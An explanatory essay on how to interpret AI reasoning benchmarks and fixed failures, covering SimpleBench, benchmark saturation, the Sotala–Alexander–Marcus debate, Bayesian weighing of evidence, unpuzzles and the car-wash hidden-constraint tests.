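SimpleBench tests everyday reasoning about space, time and social situations, and includes trick questions. It has 213 questions with six options each, and each model answers every question five times, according to Epoch AI's guide, *SimpleBench*. Nine people averaged 83.7 percent. The makers long advertised that people outscored every model they had tested, but by late 2026 they had struck out that claim.

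SimpleBench scores have roughly doubled since o1-preview's 41.7 percent in 2024. Gemini 3 Pro led in November 2025 with 76.4 percent, and the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko recorded Claude Fable 5 taking the lead in June 2026 with 81.9 percent. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's record of the leaderboard on 8 September, lists the latest scores as 86.6 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, 86.5 for GPT-6 Astra Pro and 83.6 for GPT-6 Astra. Tabbit couldn't recheck these figures later, but they fit the makers' decision to withdraw the claim.

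The evidence that models' scores rose is much stronger than the evidence that they passed the human average. Nine people answered 25 questions each, and with only 225 answers, their average has a margin of error of about five points either way. Differences between the people would make it wider. The best models score within that margin, so they could be slightly better or slightly worse than the average person of the kind tested.

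It is hard to tell from SimpleBench why specific failures disappear. More computation per answer seems to explain only part of the rise in scores. GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that uses more computation per answer, scored 61.6 percent, against 56.7 for GPT-5 at its high setting and 83.6 for GPT-6 Astra. But the newer model may differ in data, size and reasoning training all at once. Some questions are public, so they may also have leaked into training data. The benchmark's makers also wrote the questions to be hard for the models of the time, which would favor later models that make different mistakes.

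### When whole benchmarks stop separating models

The same uncertainty affects benchmarks in general. Saturation is the point at which leading models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured it in 60 text benchmarks by comparing the best model's score, *s*<sub>1</sub>, with the fifth best, *s*<sub>5</sub>:

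saturation index = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>5</sub>) / the estimated error in that difference

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows beyond what chance would explain. To estimate the error, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions rather than the number itself, so that very large benchmarks wouldn't dominate. If the best model scores 95 percent and the fifth 92 percent, the index is 0.86 for a benchmark with 400 questions, which they class as high, and 0.48 for one with 10,000 questions, which is moderate.

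Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation, but the effect of benchmark size is partly built into the saturation formula. The effect of age was modest. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43 percent were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old, and this trend on its own was not statistically significant. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. They give ARC-AGI as an example, though by November 2026 the best models from three companies had reached 98.5 percent on its first version, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

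If leaked answers were the main cause of saturation, benchmarks with hidden questions should last longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference and concluded that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation, but they compared 56 public benchmarks with only four private ones. Even if half of public benchmarks saturate and only a quarter of private ones do, there is about a one in four chance that at least two of four private benchmarks would be saturated, which is at or above the public rate. The study therefore gives little reason to think that hiding the questions is useless.

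Akhtar and colleagues suspect that the top models' scores gradually converge because developers keep trying to improve on a fixed test, even if no test questions leak into the training data. They acknowledge that their data can't identify the cause. Scores would also converge if the models had mastered the task.

Equal scores can also hide real differences. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used only questions that models had answered correctly and had a language model compare their full solutions in pairs. Predictions of ability on harder questions had about a fifth as much error when based on these comparisons as when based only on the saturated scores. Hiding the models' reasoning made the predictions three to four times worse in coding, cybersecurity and science. The same failure can therefore disappear in two models that still differ in how well they handle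 harder questions. However, comparisons by models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

### Which causes the evidence can separate

Outsiders can write new problems, withhold tools and shorten a model's working to test whether leaked answers, tools or longer reasoning explain why a failure disappeared. The clearest evidence comes from planning, where newer models improved on freshly generated tasks without tools, so leaked answers and code can't be the main cause. Longer reasoning is probably part of the cause, given the results for QwQ-32B and the extra tokens that Gemini 3.1 Pro needed.

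Outsiders can't vary a commercial model's training data in the same way. Reasoning models learn to write out long reasoning by practising on large numbers of problems, so a model that reasons at greater length has usually practised on similar problems too. A developer may have included planning tasks with random names among those problems, either to raise a benchmark score or as a small part of a much broader collection. If the developer left them out, the skill carried over from mathematics and programming. The published scores are compatible with all three possibilities. Developers also rarely disclose the size of their commercial models, so it is hard to say how much scale contributed.

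An experiment with an open model could separate some of these causes. Researchers could give two copies the same reinforcement learning, except that they leave renamed planning problems out of one copy's training, and test both on Mystery Blocksworld. For commercial models, the nearest substitute is to write problems after a model's release, keep them private, and give them to each later model with the same prompt.

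## What does a fixed failure prove?

Outsiders often can't tell why a failure disappeared, so people disagree about how much its disappearance proves. Kaj Sotala argued in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs for AGI* (2025) that a new model's success on tasks that earlier models had failed would be no evidence of general ability. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had claimed in 2022 that bigger models would fix this kind of error as part of normal progress.

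Both are partly right. A pass on a well-known question proves very little, but a run of passes on new questions can be strong evidence if the questions differ enough from one another.

### Sotala's argument

Sotala's post appeared on the forum LessWrong in April 2025 and collected failures by leading models on tasks that seem easy. Claude, told to ask exactly one question at a time, kept asking several. In a story that Claude was helping to write, a character left her jacket in a closet with an object in its pocket, then touched the object in her pocket later in the scene. The argument has five steps:

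1. Given what else the models could do, anyone would have expected them to succeed at these tasks.
2. Their training must already have included many similar tasks, so the failures suggest that they generalise poorly.
3. A little training on any one of the tasks would remove the failure.
4. Later success on the same tasks may therefore reflect only that training, and is no evidence that a model can handle something new.
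5. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system as flexible as a person, has to handle new things by definition, so language models will need some further breakthrough to get there.

Sotala never claimed that any of the tasks were impossible for a language model. The third step is the best supported, because Zhao and colleagues fixed their small networks' failures on a whole type of problem with very few examples. The second step is weaker, because a model can fail an easy task for reasons other than poor generalisation, such as tokenisation or a bad choice of method.

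### The sliding-tile puzzle

One task was a sliding puzzle with six named pieces and three empty squares. A piece can move up, down or sideways into an empty square, and Sotala asked for the smallest number of moves from the start to the target.

| Start | | | Target | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | Leaf | (empty) | Snake | Star | Flower |
| Bell | Snake | Star | (empty) | Sun | (empty) |
| (empty) | Flower | (empty) | Leaf | (empty) | Bell |

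The answer is 15. Each move takes one piece one square. Sun, Snake and Star must each travel at least two squares, and Leaf, Bell and Flower at least three, so any solution needs at least 15 moves. A solution of that length exists.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that it had double-checked its solution, but the solution included an illegal move, and pieces disappeared from its diagrams and later reappeared. DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 each moved a piece diagonally. GPT-4.5 also gave 30 moves as the minimum, with no real justification.

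Claude did much better when Sotala first asked how one might solve such puzzles in general. It named a suitable algorithm, and when Sotala then gave it the same board, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. So Claude had the knowledge it needed but didn't use it when given the puzzle without the general question first. Sotala considered this a common kind of failure in language models.

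Commenters soon reported successes. OpenAI's o4-mini, released that week, answered 15 on its first attempt and listed valid moves when asked. Two other OpenAI models, o3 and o1, solved the puzzle by writing a breadth-first search, the method Korf and Schultze had used on the 15 puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the same search but didn't run it, and answered 23.

Targeted repair can't explain these successes, because OpenAI had released o1 months before the post and must have finished training o4-mini before anyone there could have read it. But sliding puzzles are a textbook use of breadth-first search, so the models may have succeeded by turning an unfamiliar problem into a very familiar one. Sotala accepted the program as a fair solution, commenting that anything that gives the right result counts.

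### Why Sotala became less confident

In the post, Sotala was originally about 70 percent confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture, arguing that a longer chain of thought does not help if the model is reasoning in the wrong direction or making illegal moves.

In the comments, Sotala then considered how reasoning models might succeed after all. A model could learn to go through its instructions one by one, or to check whether anything it had just written contradicted something established earlier. These habits would catch many unrelated errors, including several in the post. Sotala cut the figure to 30 percent at most, citing this plausible way for the models to generalise rather than the news that they could now solve the puzzle. The change of mind therefore fits the original argument.

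Another commenter pointed out that predictions of this kind have a poor record. Critics often name something that language models can't do and call it a fundamental limit, and the next models do it a few months later. The commenter had once picked the strongest challenges to the generality of language models, and performance on them improved dramatically within four months.

Sotala replied that the prediction that models will keep showing puzzling weaknesses on tasks nobody has trained them for has a better record. By that standard, the people who announce after each release that the weaknesses have gone have the poor record. Both descriptions of the record can be true, because particular failures can be fixed while others remain.

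### Alexander reruns Marcus's failures

Alexander's *My Bet* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) describes a cycle. A new model does amazing things. A critic, usually the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, shows that it fails trivial tasks and concludes that it lacks real intelligence. Then a bigger model of the same kind passes those tasks, and the critics find slightly harder ones.

Alexander took nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and gave them to a 2022 version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking is. On six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, the newer version scored four and a half. Alexander also tried a similar question alongside each GPT-2 prompt, to check that OpenAI hadn't just added Marcus's examples to the training data.

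This method could only find improvement, because Alexander retested only the failures. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) reran their whole set, including the prompts that GPT-3 had passed. It passed 45 percent of 157 tests in 2020 and 50 percent of 80 tests in 2022, a difference small enough that chance could easily produce it. Some answers got worse. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly answered that if two of six frogs leave a log and three more join, there are seven, but in 2022 it answered five.

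Davis and Marcus marked strictly, and they agreed that the newer answers were less bizarre and kept to the subject better.

The next model, GPT-4, answered all 15 prompts correctly, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a 2023 forum post. One commenter suspected that OpenAI had trained it on the prompts. Another doubted that merely including web pages about the prompts in the training data would have helped, since those pages mostly showed the wrong answers. A third reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. This is better evidence of improved reasoning than the 15 correct answers, but a couple of prompts is a very small sample.

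### The bet on image composition

Alexander also made a bet about image generators. In 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 tended to include the right objects but combine them wrongly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. A reader called Vitor thought this showed that it had no internal model of the world, and bet Alexander $100 that the problem would still exist in three years.

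They agreed on five prompts, including the fox, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, and a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. The best model available on 1 June 2025 would produce ten images for each. Alexander would win if at least three prompts each had an image that was right in every detail.

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
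| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge, a data-labelling company |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Gwern, the agreed judge |

In September 2022, Alexander counted three passes for Imagen and declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (Astral Codex Ten). Readers objected that the images weren't quite right, Surge's evaluators agreed, and Alexander withdrew the claim. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) reports the final result.

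The bet's terms were generous enough that an unreliable model could win. A model that gets only one image in five right has an 89 percent chance of producing at least one correct image in ten, and so about a 99 percent chance of passing at least three of the five prompts. But GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try, which such a model would do only about once in 3,000 attempts.

Alexander draws the broad conclusion from this that what people call real understanding is pattern-matching at a deeper level, and that models keep reaching deeper levels. The same post also reports that GPT-4o couldn't quite draw a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. Alexander compares the model to a person who hears a long request once and can't keep all of it in mind.

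### Marcus's replies

Marcus had made the main objection three years earlier, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022). He accepted that newer models passed many of the old prompts, but wrote that what mattered was whether the general kind of failure persisted. He offered a bet that a day with GPT-4 would be enough to find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected the same result, so the bet couldn't have settled their disagreement.

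In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus conceded that Alexander had won but denied that GPT-4o had mastered composition. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and a developer could also have made extra training examples like them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for a new scene with five characters, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

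That prompt was new, but it was also harder than any of the five in the bet because it asked for more figures, most of them with unusual bodies or belongings. Image models get less accurate as prompts include more objects, even when each request is ordinary. In *SANEval* (2026), GPT Image 1 scored 0.62 for giving objects the right colour when the prompt had one object, and 0.45 when it had more than ten. Marcus's test therefore can't show whether GPT-4o had only learned the published prompts or was reaching the limit that Alexander described.

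Ernest Davis, Marcus's longtime collaborator, ran a fairer comparison in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025). He repeated 17 prompts from November 2024, such as a rabbit with four ears and a violin with no bridge. ChatGPT had failed 11 of them even after three tries with feedback. By July 2025, it failed only four of those 11, and most of its wrong answers were much closer to correct. These prompts were public too. When Google released its Nano Banana image model, Marcus changed the details of the rabbit prompt to rule out training on that exact problem. In *What scaling does and doesn't buy you*, he presented the result, a single picture, as another failure.

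*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) is a larger test, with 801 new prompts written to be very hard, such as one for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. The best image model, Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement in 23.9 percent of the images that the graders could score. Four successive OpenAI image models scored 5.2, 6.0, 10.2 and 14.9 percent. Since the prompts were new, the rise can't come from developers fixing those particular failures. The results support both the critics' claim that failures remain easy to find and Alexander's claim that newer models do better on more than the published examples.

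The rise doesn't show that size alone is responsible. In *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) argue that simple scaling can't fix composition. A test by Hu and colleagues suggests that part of the weakness comes from something other than the drawing. OpenAI's latest image model scored 14.9 percent on the original prompts and 33.0 percent after GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrote them. On prompts that needed a hidden calculation, like the one about the dice, its score rose from 6.5 to 55.8 percent, but on spatial prompts it fell from 18.4 to 12.5 percent.

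The remaining errors are also more specific than they were in 2022. In *LogicVal* (2026), Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image got perfect scores on most prompts about the properties or number of objects. But it scored only 0.2 out of 1, and GPT-Image-2 scored zero, on prompts that required every object in a certain relation to another object to have some property.

### How much one pass is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much a result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model is either a general reasoner, which solves a type of problem in whatever form it comes, or a narrow one, which solves only what closely resembles its training. Then:

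odds after the result = odds before × P(result | general) / P(result | narrow)

The last fraction is called the likelihood ratio. It depends on how often each kind of model would produce the result, and these made-up but plausible rates show how much that matters:

| Result | General reasoner | Narrow model | The result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a question before anyone publishes it | 95% | 10% | General, 9.5 to 1 |
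| Fails a question before anyone publishes it | 5% | 90% | Narrow, 18 to 1 |
| Passes the published question after a repair | 95% | 85% | General, 1.1 to 1 |
| Passes an unseen variant | 90% | 30% | General, 3 to 1 |
| Fails an unseen variant | 10% | 70% | Narrow, 7 to 1 |

Someone who starts at even odds and sees a repaired model pass the published question should move only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53 percent. Sotala's "zero evidence" is therefore a slight exaggeration. It would be exactly right if a narrow repair produced a pass on that question as often as general reasoning does.

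The table also shows why Sotala can consistently count failures as strong evidence but not later successes. Before publication, both outcomes would have been informative. Publication makes a narrow model much more likely to pass, so a later pass is almost no evidence against narrowness, though the original failure is still as informative as it was.

This depends on someone having trained the model on the published question. If there is only a 50 percent chance that training covered it, a narrow model passes 47.5 percent of the time, halfway between its pass rates of 10 percent without that training and 85 percent with it. A pass then favours general reasoning by two to one. The chance that OpenAI had trained o1 on the exact sliding puzzle board it solved was almost zero, so its success was stronger evidence of general reasoning than Sotala's argument implies.

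Variants provide much stronger evidence because their effects multiply. If a model passes nine of ten independent unseen variants, the nine passes contribute a factor of 3<sup>9</sup>, or 19,683, and the one failure divides this by 7, so the combined evidence favours general reasoning by about 2,800 to 1.

### When the variants are too much alike

That figure assumes that passing one variant makes a narrow model no more likely to pass the next, which is rarely true. If an experimenter makes ten variants by changing the names in one question, a model trained on that question's pattern may pass them all. In the extreme case, where a narrow model passes either all the variants or none, ten passes are no stronger evidence than one, and the ratio stays at three to one.

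Even a little dependence between the results greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the narrow model's training happened to cover the whole family of variants. If it did, the model passes each variant 90 percent of the time; otherwise, about 23 percent. Its average is still 30 percent, as before. But nine passes out of ten now favour general reasoning by only about 10 to 1, because almost every narrow model that scores so well had training that covered the family.

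Drawing variants from different families strengthens the evidence, while adding more from the same family doesn't. With 90 passes out of 100 in one family, the ratio is still about 10 to 1, because a general reasoner and a narrow model that knows the family would score the same. But if the ten variants come from five unrelated families, two from each, and the narrow model has a separate one in ten chance of knowing each family, the same nine passes favour general reasoning by about 800 to 1.

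Few models fit either description exactly. Wu and colleagues' results for GPT-4 suggested a continuum between reasoning and reciting, and a model that passes 60 percent of unseen variants is somewhere in the middle. For such a model, estimating the pass rate on each family is more useful than classifying it as one kind or the other.

### Is one failure worth more than one success?

With the rates in the table, a failure on an unseen variant favours the narrow model by 7 to 1, while a success favours the general reasoner by only 3 to 1. This is because a general reasoner seldom fails easy questions, whereas a narrow model passes some of them by luck or because they resemble its training data. But 7 to 1 is far from proof, and three successes on unrelated variants would outweigh one failure.

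A failure is much weaker evidence if someone went looking for it. Suppose a critic tries 20 new prompts and publishes only the failures. A general reasoner that fails one prompt in ten has an 88 percent chance of failing at least one of the 20, and a narrow model will almost certainly fail at least one. If the two kinds of model seemed equally likely beforehand, learning that the critic found a failure raises the probability that the model is narrow to only about 53 percent. A pass on a published question shifts the probability by about the same amount in the other direction.

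This is why the number of attempts matters. Marcus wrote in 2025 that finding half a dozen clear failures in GPT-4o had taken less than an hour, but he did not say how many attempts it took. Davis and Marcus's earlier study listed every prompt and answer, so readers could see that GPT-3 had failed about as often as it succeeded.

### People also depend on familiar material

A failure is evidence that an AI lacks general reasoning only if a general reasoner would rarely fail in the same way. People are the usual example of general reasoners, and they fail some simple problems most of the time.

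In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Gick and Holyoak studied how well people apply the solution of one problem to another. In one problem, a doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about one person in ten thought of this unaided. In this line of experiments, many people first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. Most of them still missed the solution, but most found it once the experimenters hinted that the story might help. Similarly, Claude had the method for the sliding puzzle but used it only after a question brought it to mind.

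The psychologist Peter Wason devised the selection task in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Typically, only around a tenth of people get this right. Far more succeed at a version with the same logical form, in which the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, and they choose whom to check from a beer drinker, a cola drinker, an adult and a child.

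*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) compared people and language models on the selection task and two other kinds of logic problem. Both tended to reason better when the content fitted what they already believed or knew. Doing worse on unfamiliar content is therefore not enough to show that a system can't reason, since people can reason and show the same pattern.

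Alexander made a similar point in a follow-up on Astral Codex Ten. A five-year-old scored 73 percent on the questions Marcus had put to GPT, compared with 63 percent for GPT-3. One child and about 15 questions can't establish much, but a child who fails a quarter of such questions can still reason. Alexander also cited interviews by the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria. Luria told an Uzbek peasant that bears are white wherever there is always snow and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, then asked what colour the bears there were. The peasant declined to say, because he had seen only black bears. This may show reluctance more than inability to reason from a stranger's premises, since he said he would believe an old man who had been there and seen a white bear.

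The commenters on Sotala's post disagreed about what human weaknesses mean for language models. One wrote that almost all students fail to apply what they learn at school to new areas without explicit prompting. Another replied that this reflects badly on schools, not on the human brain. People and models also recover from mistakes differently. One commenter, working through Sotala's puzzle in plain text without drawing or copying, repeatedly lost track of the pieces but noticed each time, went back, and solved it in 15 moves. When Sotala asked Claude about its illegal move, Claude offered a correction that was also illegal.

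### Can anyone refute Sotala's argument?

GPT-4.5 had been a disappointment, which suggested that larger models were no longer generalising much better. Sotala would take the idea that scaling could lead to AGI more seriously if scaling went back to improving generalisation at its earlier rate. That is a real test, though outsiders can measure better generalisation more easily than they can show that scale caused it. Gemini 3.1 Pro planned almost as well with random names as with familiar ones, which is the kind of improvement Sotala asked for, whatever caused it.

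The forecast that models will keep showing puzzling weaknesses on untrained tasks is harder to refute. Someone who searches long enough will probably find a weakness in any system, including a person. If a model succeeds, a defender of the forecast can always suggest that its training covered the task, as with the long-tail account.

The forecast can be tested if it includes a rate and a date. Alexander gave a 66 percent chance that, before 2030, a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems, and suggested beating a ten-year-old as a possible standard. Marcus predicted that failures of composition will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. To settle Marcus's prediction fairly, the two sides would have to agree beforehand on how many prompts a critic may try, how hard the prompts may be for a person, and how many failures count as "easy to find".

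## Can paired questions show whether an answer follows the logic?

Many variants of a puzzle keep the original answer, so a model that has memorised it can pass them too. A minimal pair avoids this problem because its two questions differ by one small edit that changes the correct answer. A model that follows the logic has to change its answer as well, while one that responds to the familiar wording will give the same answer twice.

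### Famous puzzles made trivial

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Malek, Ge and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles from the web and made each one trivial with as few changes as possible. They call the edited versions "unpuzzles".

One of the originals is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The problem is to determine whether they can all end up the same colour, and they can't. Each meeting takes one chameleon from each of two groups and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two groups either stays the same or changes by three. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two groups would be empty and the difference between them would be zero. But the differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and steps of three can't turn any of these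 into zero.

The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Every purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon. A third version has the same easy logic but is about football fans. There are 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The Spurs and Arsenal fans can pair off in the same way.

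OpenAI's o1 correctly answered "yes" to the chameleon unpuzzle, but for a bad reason. It used the kind of remainder argument that solves the original, found that this did not rule out an all-maroon island, and concluded that the island could become all maroon. An argument of this kind can show that an outcome is impossible, but not that it is possible. Its answer did not include pairing purple chameleons with yellow ones.

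The o1 model got another unpuzzle wrong. The Linda problem, devised by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes a woman with strong political views and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller and a feminist activist. The answer is "bank teller", because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In the unpuzzle, the description states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and the options are "bank teller" and "active in the feminist movement". The model chose "bank teller" and explained the original problem.

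On the full set of 97, all ten models scored lower on the trivial versions than on the originals. GPT-4o fell from 75.3 to 19.6 percent and o3 from 87.6 to 74.2 percent. Malek and colleagues also wrote retold versions of 64 unpuzzles with short answers that are easy to mark. These are some of the scores on that subset:

| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version, retold |
|---|---|---|---|
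| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models tested on this subset did better on the retold versions. The two trivial versions have the same logic and the same answer, so a model that just couldn't handle the easy logic should have done equally badly on both. They differ mainly in that one looks like a famous puzzle, so the models probably recognised the puzzle and reused its solution.

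This complicates the distribution hypothesis. If accuracy fell as problems became less familiar, retelling the unpuzzles should not have helped, because the retold wording is further from the text on the web. Models struggle with the unpuzzles because they are very close to familiar material but need a different answer.

However, the way Malek and colleagues chose the questions exaggerates the effect. The instructions for writing an unpuzzle were to check that large models still gave the original solution, and to try again if they didn't. Either o1 or one of Google's Gemini Flash models wrote the retold versions, and the researchers kept a version only if the model that wrote it also solved it. GPT-4o had no part in the rewriting and still gained 19 points, but questions that are easy for one model tend to be easy for others.

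The solutions are better evidence that o1 relied on memory. Four annotators found that 38 of its 97 solutions contained steps or assumptions that belonged to the original puzzle. In 22 of these, o1 answered wrongly by giving almost exactly the original solution. Memory may not explain all of o1's difficulty, since its score fell by 27 points from the original to the trivial versions and retelling recovered only nine of those points. The newer o3 did about as well on the trivial versions of these 64 puzzles as on the originals, and retelling raised its score by five points, or about three questions.

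### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that they wanted to wash their car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

This question resembled many everyday questions about short trips, though it was not a variant of a famous puzzle. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) suggests that models have learned from millions of examples that walking makes sense for short distances, and that they fail to apply what they know about washing cars.

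In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to the models through Opper, which gives developers access to many AI models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single run, 11 of the 53 chose to drive. Over ten more runs, five models always chose to drive and 33 never did. The five included Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, while the larger and newer Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly in four of its ten runs.

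Some of the correct answers were given for reasons that had nothing to do with the car. On the first run, Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, chose to drive. Its stated reason was that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes more pollution than driving 50 metres. It repeated this argument on the next ten runs but chose to walk every time.

A model could also pass by always choosing to drive when a question offers the choice. An experimenter can detect this habit only by asking a question for which walking is right.

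### Measuring whether the answer changes

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking about a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card. The distance and the two options are the same, but the car can stay at home. The researchers call the need to bring the car on the first trip a hidden constraint, because the question never mentions it.

Driving is the cautious action here, meaning the one that the constraint would require. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that a model chooses the cautious action when the constraint applies, and *p*<sub>R</sub> the probability that it does so after the experimenter has removed the constraint. The model's selectivity is the difference:

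*S* = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>

A model that always answers "drive" for washing the car and "walk" for buying the gift card has a selectivity of 1. A model that answers "drive" to both questions has a selectivity of 0, as does one that answers "walk" to both or chooses at random. An ordinary test, with only the car-washing question, would give the model that answers "drive" to both a perfect score.

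Li and colleagues first studied a wide range of hidden constraints with HOB, the Heuristic Override Benchmark, which has 500 prompts. When the constraint applied, 14 models gave the right answer 84.2 percent of the time on average. They averaged 61.5 percent on presence constraints, which require an object to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question. They averaged 82 to 93 percent on the other four types, which include cases where a shop doesn't offer the service or a tool can't do the job. Models did better when the misleading cue was weaker, for example when the car wash was two miles away instead of 50 metres.

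HOB can't measure selectivity well, because removing the constraint often meant rewriting most of the question. In an audit of 100 of its pairs, only four were close enough to count as minimal pairs. Li and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark, CORE-100, with much smaller edits. In one pair, they changed a couch to a lamp, which is light enough to carry.

They started with 141 candidate scenarios, drafted with the help of Claude. Five people judged each version. A pair stayed in only if at least four of them agreed on the best action in each version, and if two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed. One hundred pairs passed. In July 2026, ten models answered each version seven times by choosing between two actions. These are some of the results:

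| | Cautious action when the constraint applies | Cautious action when it doesn't | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.876 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.867 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint that applied, so it would have ranked first on an ordinary test. But when nothing required the cautious action, it still chose that action in 18.4 percent of its answers. Its selectivity is therefore 1.000 − 0.184 = 0.816, the fourth highest. DeepSeek V4 Pro's selectivity is 0.993 − 0.117 = 0.876.

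DeepSeek's lead over the human raters is too small to be meaningful, because its selectivity could be anywhere from 0.82 to 0.92 within the margin of error. The human figure is also somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the pairs.

All ten models applied a constraint that wasn't there more often than they missed one that was. An ordinary test counts only the missed constraints, so it overstated how well every model did on the pairs. GPT-5.4 scored 91.6 percent when the constraint applied and 69.4 percent when it didn't, for an average of 80.5 percent.

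By then, some leading models no longer made the original car-wash mistake, but others still did. On the 16 pairs with presence constraints, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose correctly when the constraint applied. GPT-5.4 did so only 47 percent of the time, though it was perfect on the other four types. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the ten models chose to drive only 46 percent of the time on average.

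The reason models apply constraints that aren't there is less clear. Training on the famous question may contribute by teaching them to favour driving, but it can't be the main reason, because the error was about as common for constraints unrelated to bringing a car or anything else along. The models may also be making a reasonable choice under uncertainty. Someone who drives to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, whereas someone who walks to have their car washed has to go back for it. When a model isn't sure what the user needs, it is often safer to assume the constraint applies. Selectivity counts both errors equally, so a low value doesn't always mean bad advice.

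### Distance as a competing reason

Li and colleagues also examined how the constraint affects the answer in seven models with public weights. They gave each model a question followed by the opening of a final answer, and read off the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. The score was:

*s* = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score favours walking. The score was calculated at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for a trip to the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. For the coffee shop, the score should start positive and become negative as the distance grows. If the hidden constraint determined the answer, the score for the car wash would be negative and constant across all distances.

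In all seven models, the car-wash score fell as the distance grew instead of staying flat. Its curve had much the same shape as the coffee-shop curve, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97, but was lower by a roughly constant amount. For example, at 10 metres Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash, meaning it favoured walking by about 4,400 to 1 for coffee and 130 to 1 for the car wash. The constraint greatly lowered the odds of walking but didn't change the answer, and the model still preferred walking when the car wash was a kilometre away.

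OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, so it would have passed an ordinary test. But the constraint lowered its score by only 2.5 on average, about the same as for Qwen3.5-27B, which failed. Their answers differed because GPT-OSS-120B had little preference for walking to begin with. Even for coffee 10 metres away, it favoured walking by only about 2.5 to 1, so a small shift was enough to reverse its answer.

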